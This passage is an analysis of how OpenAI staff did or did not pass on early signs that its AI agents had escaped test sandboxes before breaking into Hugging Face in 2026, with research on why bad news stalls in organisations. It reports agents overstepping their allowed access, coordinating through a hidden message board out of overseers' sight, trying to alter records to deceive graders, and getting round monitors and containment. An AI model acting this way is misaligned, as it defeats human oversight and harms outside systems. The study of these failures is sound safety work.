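# How knowledge of an AI system's safety violations travels, or fails to travel, inside the company that built it

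## Who in an AI company is meant to learn of a safety violation

Companies that develop large AI models limit what those models may do and which systems they may access, and they use both software and people to monitor compliance. When a model breaks a limit, the only record at first is a log entry or an alert. What happens next depends on who learns of the violation, whether they understand it, and whether they have the authority to stop the system.

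In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training used an error in the network settings to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* gives OpenAI's own timeline, in which the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. One person then knew that something had gone wrong, and OpenAI's rules allowed that person to end the run. Other people are responsible for holding back other training, warning the operator of an outside service and filing a report with a government agency, and they cannot start until they are told about the breach.

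### Violations in products and in models under test

A safety violation is an action by an AI system that gets past or breaks a limit its developer set on it. For example, a model commits a violation if it breaks out of its test environment, even if nobody is harmed. A factual error, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong, doesn't count.

A released product has several layers of limits. In a technical report on the July 2026 break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI says its products' limits include classifiers that block dangerous requests, standing instructions that steer the model, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they run. Customers can complain, so the company may also learn of a violation from outside. A near-deployed system, one in training, testing or internal use that the developer has not released, has no customers.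 Unless it reaches somebody else's computers, only the company's own monitors and staff can see what it does.

During many evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, the developer deliberately switches some of these layers off. Under OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), testers try to approximate everything a capable attacker could get out of the model. They therefore use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. A refusal would show how the model had learned to decline but little about its skill, and an attacker might find a way around it. Even the results from this version count only as a lower bound on what the model can do.

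The sandbox then has to provide protection that several safeguards share in a product. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems. In preliminary experiments after the July breach, OpenAI restored the product's standing instructions and surrounding software and found that this could reduce the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A sandbox also has openings, since a model under test may need software packages from outside it, and in July the agents escaped through the service that supplied those packages. OpenAI concluded in a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models and should train frontier models with no live internet access.

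### From the alert to the regulator

Knowledge of a violation usually starts with a monitor. Chain-of-thought monitoring is the automated reading of a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Before the breach, by OpenAI's account, the company had aimed it mostly at staff who used frontier models for coding, and less at research runs. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the wider system that OpenAI presented in October 2026. Lightweight classifiers screen patterns in a model's internal activity, and a random 5% of what they clear also goes on to further review. Frontier training runs and internal coding sessions skip that screen and go straight to a reviewing model, which reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the events and can check what the evaluation was for.

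A human responder learns of the case only after this. Software therefore makes both the first observation and the first judgement of what it means, and if the software wrongly dismisses a case, people may never learn of it. The monitor can also act without waiting for a person. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, it can order a stop through a central switch called Control Room, which halts a workload within 35 seconds of the decision.

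An employee may notice something that no monitor caught. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff should normally raise AI safety concerns in the course of their work, with colleagues who know the context. If that fails or feels unsafe, they can go to the Compliance team or use an anonymous line run by that team. Compliance then consults experts and may take the concern to senior leadership or to the two safety bodies described below. It may also conclude that the right people have already decided the matter. The policy sets a target of acknowledging misconduct reports within two business days and promises an update within 30 days, barring exceptional circumstances. It sets no comparable deadline for AI safety concerns.

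The on-call responder, the employee on duty who first judges an alert, receives it along with any context the monitor has gathered. This person can dismiss the alert, stop the experiment or escalate to someone with more authority to act. In its August 2026 plan, OpenAI aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and to page them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the teams on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI announced this rule after on-call staff decided in June that a suspicious run did not need to stop.

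Research and security managers come next. They should receive an assessed incident rather than a raw alert, and they deal with containment and the question of when work may resume. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new AI laws, refers to an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, under which staff decide whether an event qualifies as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. A separate plan covers cybersecurity incidents. A model that breaks out of its sandbox could fall under either plan, and OpenAI conceded in August that such behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories. It promised to clarify decision rights, meaning the recognised authority to pause, stop or restart a system, and to define more exactly which teams must join a response. That promise suggests that neither was entirely clear before.

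The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, sits above the managers. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, it receives separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then recommends whether OpenAI should deploy the model, test it further or add safeguards. The group cannot block a decision, and OpenAI's leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms, may decide without it. The framework does not name the members, as *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out.

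These reviews are scheduled around planned deployments. They cover models that OpenAI means to release, major agents that it uses only internally and, where forecasts of severe risk justify it, selected versions still in development. An alarm from a research prototype that nobody intends to release does not automatically get a review. The framework allows a fast track for a sudden risk, but someone has to request it, and that person must already have understood the alarm. OpenAI has since moved towards earlier review. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. By November the company required a safety review between stages of development, though it wrote only that the advisory group "may"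 review the resulting decisions.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees this. It can require reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI's 2024 *Update on safety and security practices* made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and said that company leadership would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee therefore gets its regular information from the people it oversees. It can demand more, but it needs a reason to ask. Directors also have further duties under company law once they have seen a warning sign.

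Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out these formal powers. Other developers divide the authority differently. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as of mid-2025, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided together, while under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, comparable decisions went to internal councils.

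People outside the company whose systems a model has accessed need to know which accounts and credentials were affected, and since when, so they can protect themselves. They may also have evidence the company lacks. In July, OpenAI's responders found stolen credentials during their own investigation, but only Hugging Face could confirm that these matched the ones involved in its break-in.

A regulator learns of an incident later. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff first analyse whether the law requires a report and, if it does, send one within the legal deadline. The regulator can then investigate or go to court. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation,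 not a court finding. OpenAI has since announced agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, which does not report to OpenAI's management, will see behaviour that monitors flagged and records of how the company intervened.

### Five steps, and how each can fail

Knowledge of a violation has to pass through five steps before the company changes the system. Each step can fail in its own way and leaves its own traces.

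| Step | What happens | Failure | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | A monitor or a person registers a sign | Not noticing | Alert logs; lists of what the monitors covered |
| Understood | Someone grasps that a model got past a limit, and what could follow | Not understanding | Incident notes, severity ratings and messages from the time |
| Passed on | The warning reaches a person with the decision right | Not passing on | Pages, emails and meeting papers, with their recipients |
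| Acted on | That person pauses, restricts or stops the system | Inaction, or a decision to carry on despite the warning | Records of decisions and reasons; logs of the run |
| Disclosed | Affected outsiders, regulators or the public learn of it | Delay or concealment | Dates of knowledge and of notice; drafts and instructions |

The order of events can change. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, responders must act before they fully understand an incident, which is sensible when a pause would do much less harm than an escape. An outsider may also publish an incident before the developer's board has heard of it.

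Better detection does not guarantee that the later steps will succeed. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through its expanded monitoring, and the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is evidence about detection, but OpenAI already knew the outcome of the incident when it ran the test, and the result cannot show how tired staff would have interpreted the alert at the time.

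### What "the company knew" can mean

"The company knew" can mean that the information was on its servers, or that its staff or directors were aware of it. After the breach, OpenAI reviewed the stored reasoning from past training runs and found that cheating and probing of infrastructure had increased as training went on. The records already existed, but OpenAI presents the pattern as something it discovered afterwards. Such records are good evidence that someone at the company could have known about a violation, but weak evidence that anyone did.

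Employees of the same company can differ in what they know about a violation. Responders had noticed by late June that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but OpenAI says the board was not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response. If both statements are true, "OpenAI knew" was true of only some employees at that time. A checkable claim about what a company knew has to name the person or role, the fact and the date.

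In a case from September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. A day after the researchers published, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes OpenAI as saying it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents. Eleven days after its acknowledgement, OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on behaviour from the previous six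 months.

If Reuters is right, there was a delay, and senior leaders' ignorance no longer explains the silence. Concealment would also require knowingly withholding a material fact from someone entitled to it, and it is unclear whether anyone was entitled to this one. The European code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web observed that a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into either category.

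Proving ignorance requires delivery records showing that the information did not reach the person, not just that person's word. Proving delay requires only the date when someone with a duty to pass the information on received it and the date when they passed it on. Those dates don't establish the reason for the gap, since an unfinished investigation and a wish to avoid embarrassment can produce the same ones. Proving concealment also requires evidence of intent, such as an instruction to leave something out, a paragraph deleted from a draft, or sworn testimony. A company's own incident report can be good evidence of dates, particularly those that embarrass the company. But it is an interested party's account of what the company's leaders understood. OpenAI's statement about its leaders in July carries only the weight of such an account until messages from the time or sworn testimony support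 it.

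## What OpenAI staff saw before the Hugging Face breach

On three occasions before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, people at the company saw signs that its agents had got past their limits. OpenAI connected the break-in with its own models on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public. The fullest account of those weeks is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the report's key findings, but the account is OpenAI's own and includes no tickets or messages in which staff discussed what they saw.

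The package service the agents escaped through was OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, a third-party program. The service could reach the internet even when a sandbox could not. Many training and test runs shared one set of credentials for it, although OpenAI meant agents in separate runs to work alone.

The table follows OpenAI's account and counts days from the start of the intrusion on 11 July.

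| Date (2026) | Who saw what | What they took it to mean | What they did, and whom they told | Days from 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | No known witness; an agent left the first message for other agents | – | – | 60 before |
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Not stated | Not stated | 46 before |
| 27 June | On-call responders, after an alert about scanning inside the research network | Agents in a security test were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems | Advised that the run need not stop; whom they advised is not stated | 14 before |
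| 5 July | Incident responders, after an outage late on 4 July | An administrator-level compromise of Artifactory | Took it offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it; OpenAI told its maker, JFrog, on 6 July | 6 before |
| 7 July | No new sign | The repairs had worked | Restarted the security tests; who approved this is not stated | 4 before |
| 17 July | OpenAI staff, after Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July | An attack on a supplier | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, about OpenAI's data | 6 after |
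| 19 July | Security staff, after an alert about unusual activity linked to Artifactory | Unexpected behaviour in a security test, with no known link to Hugging Face | Began stopping the test runs | 8 after |
| 20 July | Responders, who found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI's agents had probably carried out the break-in | Told Hugging Face; published a statement on 21 July | 9 after |

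### The agents' first messages

The earliest trace is a file that agents wrote to Artifactory on 20 April. On 8 May OpenAI accidentally gave an agent an impossible training task, which required online documents the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and left a file there in the process. On 12 May an agent in another run needed a missing file and left a note asking whether anyone else had it. From 13 May other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board.

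OpenAI does not say that any employee saw these notes as they appeared, and by its account the company failed to notice them. The agents posted the notes with credentials the company had given them, so an alarm built to catch break-ins would have had little to detect.

Agents were also active on Hugging Face itself by 13 May. OpenAI disclosed that one used a user's exposed credential that day to search for a file. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found evidence that agents took over two user accounts and sent unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story from September. He and other researchers thought this resembled an attempt to map the network for weak points, though they had no evidence that it led to a breach. Two outside experts agreed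 that the activity matched OpenAI's agents.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had disclosed the event of 13 May and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged. His reply does not make clear whether anyone at OpenAI noticed the probing in May. The experiment OpenAI describes was allowed to use the internet, so an alarm for forbidden connections would have missed the probing. To notice it, a person or a program would have had to check what the agent was doing online.

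### What an internal team saw in late May

On 26 May agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the message board. Around the same time, OpenAI says, an internal team observed an agent using the board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say which team it was, how it made the discovery, whether it told anyone or whether it tried to stop the activity. A research team debugging a training run might have treated the episode as a fault in the run, while a security team would have had more reason to escalate it.

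OpenAI says that the team saw internet access that the rules forbade, but not that the team knew how the agents had obtained it. Agents were getting online by more than one route that day. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that OpenAI said it knew in late May that its models were using a software flaw to get online, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI's wording supports. Forbidden access can look like a wrong setting, so an employee who knew that a model had exploited a flaw to get it would have had a much stronger reason to call for help.

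The sighting may also have come before OpenAI began training the model that later did most of the damage. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) used video of a talk OpenAI staff gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. He writes that training of a new "highly persistent" model began on 11 June, 16 days after the first internet access through Artifactory. OpenAI also describes the main model behind the breach as "highly persistent". If they are the same model, closing the message board in May would have kept it from learning there. The match is uncertain because Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which covered the same talk, traces one of the models in the breach to tests that began on 7 May.

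OpenAI's agents were also posting on the German wiki during these weeks. Willison writes that they started on 24 May and stopped on 22 June, "presumably because OpenAI shut them down". If his guess is right, someone at the company had noticed and stopped misbehaving agents five days before the next alert about Artifactory.

### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June a cybersecurity tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way towards other systems. Some staff therefore knew, two weeks before the breach, that agents were coordinating through Artifactory, the service they would later escape through.

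The on-call staff nevertheless advised that stopping the run was not required. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes this as a determination by the on-call staff. OpenAI's word "advised" suggests that someone else received the advice and may have had the authority to decide. OpenAI does not identify that person or give the reasons for the advice.

The alert may have looked harmless because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, and a responder could have taken scanning as a sign that they were doing the task. Staff may also have come to treat escapes as routine repairs. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, an unnamed OpenAI employee told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that staff always tried to patch the gaps. This is a single anonymous remark, and it cannot explain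 the advice given on 27 June.

The responders also seem to have missed how far the agents had got. On the evening of 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created accounts of their own. By 29 June they could run commands on the service. OpenAI says its staff found this compromise only on 5 July, eight days after the alert.

### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity brought Artifactory down. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account and altered settings, and recognised that someone had taken control of the service. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC and had a rebuilt version online by 01:16 the next morning. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog that day and restarted its security tests on 7 July.

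The company had treated the episode as a break-in to a server. It closed the route the agents had used, withdrew the credentials and warned the manufacturer. Axios reported from the talk that the company believed it had fixed the problem. That would have been a quick and competent response to an ordinary software flaw, but it left the models unchanged, and OpenAI had trained some of these agents while the message board and the internet route were open. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again. Later that day they found another way to leave each other messages.

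In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published on the same day as the technical report, OpenAI concedes that it had not yet understood what the message board and the internet access implied for containment and alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developer intends. OpenAI had at least one further clue, as its table of events records three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. The table does not show what made the attempts or whether anyone saw them before the restart.

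27 June was a Saturday, 5 July was the Sunday of a US holiday weekend, and the alert of 19 July came on a Sunday. OpenAI doesn't mention staffing as a factor, and the pattern may be chance. Shift records would show who was working and how much help they could call on.

### From the breach to the public statement

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it through its own AI-assisted monitoring (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026) and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI says the staff who wrote did not suspect its agents.

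OpenAI staff could have connected the Hugging Face breach with an incident in their own company. Hugging Face had blamed "an autonomous AI agent system", according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a July Reuters story in The Straits Times. Twelve days before the enquiry, OpenAI's incident responders had found that agents in a hacking test had taken over an internal service. OpenAI does not say whether any of those responders read Hugging Face's announcement or knew about the enquiry.

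Unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems set off the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Agents were by then moving through those systems, in attacks that OpenAI says played no part in the compromise of Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring therefore never detected the intrusion at Hugging Face, and the company learned of its role only because its agents had also attacked its own systems.

On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face also said its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service. OpenAI connected the agents to the intrusion nine days after it began, seven days after it ended and three days after making its own enquiry as a customer.

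OpenAI's public statement followed within a day. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* quotes passages in which the company acknowledged that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that two days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions about the incident, saying the company was still investigating.

### What "not apparent to leaders" admits

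In its technical report, OpenAI says that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" on 5 and 6 July. The post refers only to the leaders responsible for the 5 July incident, and contrasts their ignorance with the internal team's sighting in late May. OpenAI thus admits that what one part of the company knew had not reached, or had not registered with, the people who most needed it.

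The wording covers two failures. Leaders may not have known that the board existed, although responders had identified it eight days earlier, or they may have known about it and not understood its significance. OpenAI joins the two with "and" and doesn't say which applied to which leaders. If none of them had known about the board, OpenAI would have had no need to add that they missed its significance.

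Nextgov's account of the August talk, *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026), reports that the company "deleted the message board" as part of the July repairs, and the accounts by Axios and Willison describe the same step. If engineers deleted the board deliberately, they knew at the time that it existed. OpenAI's post instead describes the clearing of the board as a side effect of rebuilding the service. Both versions could be true if engineers knew about the board and their leaders did not, or the speakers may have compressed events they understood only later. The tickets from 5 and 6 July would show whether the engineers knew about the board when they cleared it.

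None of the three accounts of the talk mentions the sighting in May or the alert of 27 June. Nextgov says the July outage alerted engineers to the problem. OpenAI disclosed the earlier signs three weeks later in the text of its technical report, but left both out of the long table of events at the end. That table details what the agents did and includes several actions by responders. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that staff first saw something wrong on 5 July.

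OpenAI's sentence does not make clear whether executives knew. "Leaders responsible for incident detection and response" could mean senior security managers or the people running a single incident, and does not necessarily include the heads of research, the Safety Advisory Group or the chief executive. The technical report first mentions executives as receiving regular updates once OpenAI had identified the scope of the activity in July. OpenAI does not say whether they had heard anything earlier. Two employees had warned executives by e-mail that OpenAI was not properly monitoring models under test, according to the opening of a New York Times report reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The passage concerns monitoring in general and does not mention the message board.

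### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI writes in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the post it says that they "should have", and adds that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. OpenAI admits more in the post, because "should have" implies that staff or their procedures fell short, not only that an earlier response was possible. However, the post does not mention the alert of 27 June.

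Neither sentence identifies the signals, the people who should have responded or what they should have done. OpenAI also does not say that an earlier response would have prevented the breach. That claim comes from headlines such as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

Whether that would have prevented the breach depends on the response. Stopping the one ExploitGym run on 27 June might have achieved little, because agents in other runs could still have used the board. The repairs of 5 and 6 July were much more thorough, but the agents got round them within two days. Leaving the tests off after 5 July would have been more effective. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on evaluations that OpenAI restarted on 7 July, when its staff already knew that agents in such a test had taken over a server. A rule that kept the tests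 off until someone could explain the agents' behaviour, and not just the flaw they had used, would probably have prevented the breach of 11 July, even if nobody had foreseen an attack on Hugging Face.

### What Reuters' sources said about earlier tests

A month before the technical report, Reuters had described some of this from unnamed sources. Three said that OpenAI's technology had behaved strangely before the agents' escape. In one case, an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, explaining how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints. One source said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether either episode was related to the breach. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but, according to The Straits Times, did not respond when Reuters asked what they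 were.

OpenAI's later account largely confirms the claim about notes, although it describes agents writing to one another rather than to future versions of themselves. The claim about disconnected monitoring remains unconfirmed. OpenAI acknowledges that models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work to deceive an automated grader, but says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see.

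In Reuters' account, the source did not say who or what had disconnected the monitoring. The Decoder reported that models had shut the systems down, which goes beyond Reuters' report. An engineer who switches off a monitor to get a test running creates a different problem from a model that disables one. OpenAI denied the claim without explanation, so its denial does not help distinguish between the two cases.

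Reuters' sources also said that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the amount of data these produced. That could help to explain why nobody connected the signs of May, June and July, but it doesn't explain the advice of 27 June, because responders had already picked out the relevant activity by then.

### Would today's monitoring have given a useful warning?

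OpenAI claims that the monitoring it had by late August would have caught the "initial relevant activity" and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It already had chain-of-thought monitors in July, but they did not run on these evaluations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that the company's monitoring was inadequate and had failed to alert the researchers running the test. That is a fair reading of the period from 8 to 13 July, and extending the monitors to evaluations is an obvious remedy.

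The claim is weaker as a prediction. OpenAI says in the post that, while investigating, it used hindsight to improve its monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches) for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. A monitor tuned to these events should perform well on them, but that is less evidence that it would catch an escape that takes another form. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate in the post or the technical report, which matters because responders who receive many false alarms may begin to doubt the real ones.

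In OpenAI's later replay, the improved system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach. If the breach began when the agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, then 30 hours earlier was late evening on 9 July. OpenAI's table has agents reaching the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, almost two days before that. "More than 30 hours" could allow for an earlier alert. If it means only slightly more, even the improved system would have raised no alert at the first escape.

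A day's notice would still have been enough if the people paged had stopped the tests. On 19 July responders began stopping runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime the agents read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account. At that pace, a page on the evening of 9 July would have led to a shutdown about a day before the first data left Hugging Face. On 27 June, however, responders had received an alert and identified the message board, and the run carried on. From a page on 9 July they would have learned much the same about the agents, and also that they had internet access. The outcome would have depended on whether responders still regarded such behaviour as acceptable in a hacking test, so OpenAI's new rule on pausing matters at least as much as its new monitors.

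OpenAI's claim also covers only the days just before the breach. The first messages appeared during training runs in May. OpenAI says it was already monitoring models' reasoning in "many" of its frontier training runs before the incident, but it does not say whether the May runs were among them. If they were, the monitors either missed the message board or raised alerts that nobody acted on. METR (2026), a research group that examined the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, could not answer this because its work did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own investigation process.

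## Why warnings weaken or stop on the way up

Some of OpenAI's responders knew of the agents' message board a week before the July outage, yet by the company's account the leaders who handled it missed the board or its significance. Research on organisations describes several ordinary ways this can happen without anyone hiding anything. People soften bad news for the person it will hurt, and employees decide that raising a problem is risky or pointless. Specialists pass on a signal that others cannot interpret. Some teams punish people who admit something is wrong. Economists have added that a report loses detail whenever the person making it and the person receiving it want different responses.

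### Softening bad news

The mum effect is people's reluctance to pass on bad news, especially to those above them. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser demonstrated it in a 1970 laboratory experiment, which *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) summarises. Each of 36 subjects was doing a dummy task when an experimenter announced that another participant, who was out of the room, should phone home for good news or bad news. That participant, an actor, then walked in. All but one of the subjects told him he had a message. When the news was good, 82% also told him so, but when it was bad only 26% did, even after he asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

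Most subjects in the bad-news group therefore told the truth but left out the most important part. An engineer does something similar by telling a manager that "there was some odd activity overnight" without mentioning that a model had reached the internet.

In a 1972 follow-up, Tesser, Rosen and Mary Conlee varied who came back into the room. If a bystander returned, 85% of subjects explained that the other person's call had come and whether the news was good or bad. Every subject passed on good news to the person concerned, but only half passed on bad news. In a company, an engineer might likewise speak freely to colleagues on other projects but vaguely to the head of the project that would have to stop, so that knowledge of a violation spreads among colleagues faster than it reaches management.

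Psychologists disagree about why people hesitate to share bad news. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam result. On a seven-point scale, their average reluctance to share it was 5.4 for a fail and 2.3 for a pass. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of blame did. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013) timed women in 165 pairs as they delivered news, and the results fitted concern for their own image better. An earlier experiment by Charles Bond and Evan Anderson, described in The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, also fits that explanation. People giving out test results were slower with bad ones only when they believed they were visible to the test-taker.

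The two studies that recorded behaviour both support the self-presentation explanation, and behaviour is better evidence than responses to an imagined scenario. The motive affects which remedy will work, because an anonymous reporting line protects an employee's image but does little for someone who is reluctant to ruin a colleague's launch.

A clear instruction to pass bad news on may help in either case. In an experiment, Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers and told them to pass budget decisions on to the supervisors below them. When the news was bad, the students chose to deliver it face to face more often than by memo or telephone, though the researchers had expected them to avoid this by sending memos. Head and colleagues suggest that the managerial role and the explicit order to pass the news on may explain the difference from earlier studies. But the students were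 sending bad news down to people who had no power over them.

### Bad news in software projects

In *Why didn't somebody tell me?*, Keil, Smith and colleagues write that senior managers can take weeks, months or even years to become fully aware that a large project has gone wrong. Keil and Smith have spent two decades testing why, working with other researchers. In an experiment about a troubled software project, described in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) varied how much harm would follow if an employee kept quiet and how much wrongdoing the employee had observed. These factors helped to explain people's reluctance to report.

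*The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment almost exactly and confirmed only part of the finding. People who thought bad news ought to be reported felt more responsible for reporting it, though only inside the organisation. But observed wrongdoing had no significant effect on that sense of responsibility, and seeing a project as riskier did not necessarily convince people that its status ought to be reported. People who felt more responsible were also more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, whereas in the original experiment they were less reluctant. A company therefore cannot assume that the staff who feel most responsible for reporting a problem will take it to their own manager.

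MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* brings together the later studies by Keil, Smith and their colleagues. In one study of 56 experienced software project managers, 60% of status reports were biased, and the bias was more than twice as likely to make a project look better than worse. In other studies, employees were less likely to report a problem if they thought it was their own fault or believed they still had time to fix it. Project managers also biased their reports more when the executive receiving them had more influence over their careers.

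The belief that there is still time to fix a problem seems especially relevant to safety violations. An engineer who can close a gap in a sandbox before the next run has an honest reason to fix it first and report it later. By then, the report is mainly about the repair, with the model's behaviour as background.

Adding auditors can make reporting worse. In several state government projects, staff who distrusted the auditors tried to obstruct their questioning. The auditors concluded that the staff were incompetent or deceptive and scrutinized them more closely, which made the staff even more defensive.

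### Problems that everyone knows about and nobody raises

The mum effect concerns a particular message and recipient, but employee silence is broader because it can begin before anyone has composed a message. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in a theoretical article in 2000 that employees come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or futile. They learn it from one another's stories and from watching what happens to people who complain, and the belief can spread from one subject to many.

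Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, then interviewed 40 full-time employees from finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with those above them. The reasons they gave overlapped:

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience or low rank | 32.5% |
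| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| A structure or culture closed to upward communication | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| Concern about harming someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive immediate supervisor | 20% |

More people feared being labeled a troublemaker than feared formal punishment. Milliken and colleagues argue that someone with that label loses the goodwill of colleagues, gets less help and information, and ends up doing the job less well. A ban on retaliation does not prevent this, because it can happen without anyone firing or demoting the person. The quarter who thought speaking up was pointless would need to see that earlier warnings had led to changes before they raised their own.

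Twenty-six of the 34 thought that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. These interviews suggest that a dozen people can all know of a problem and stay quiet, so an investigator can't infer from their knowledge alone that management knew too.

The sample was small, and the interviewees were part-time business students who had volunteered. The 85% figure counts everyone who had ever kept silent, so it doesn't measure how often they did so or how many problems they raised without difficulty. Later work supports part of the explanation for silence. NYU Stern reports that Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that a sense of powerlessness contributed to silence in three studies: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* adds that people who feel unable to speak may withdraw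 or leave, so a company can lose the employees who were most worried.

### Warnings that arrive without their meaning

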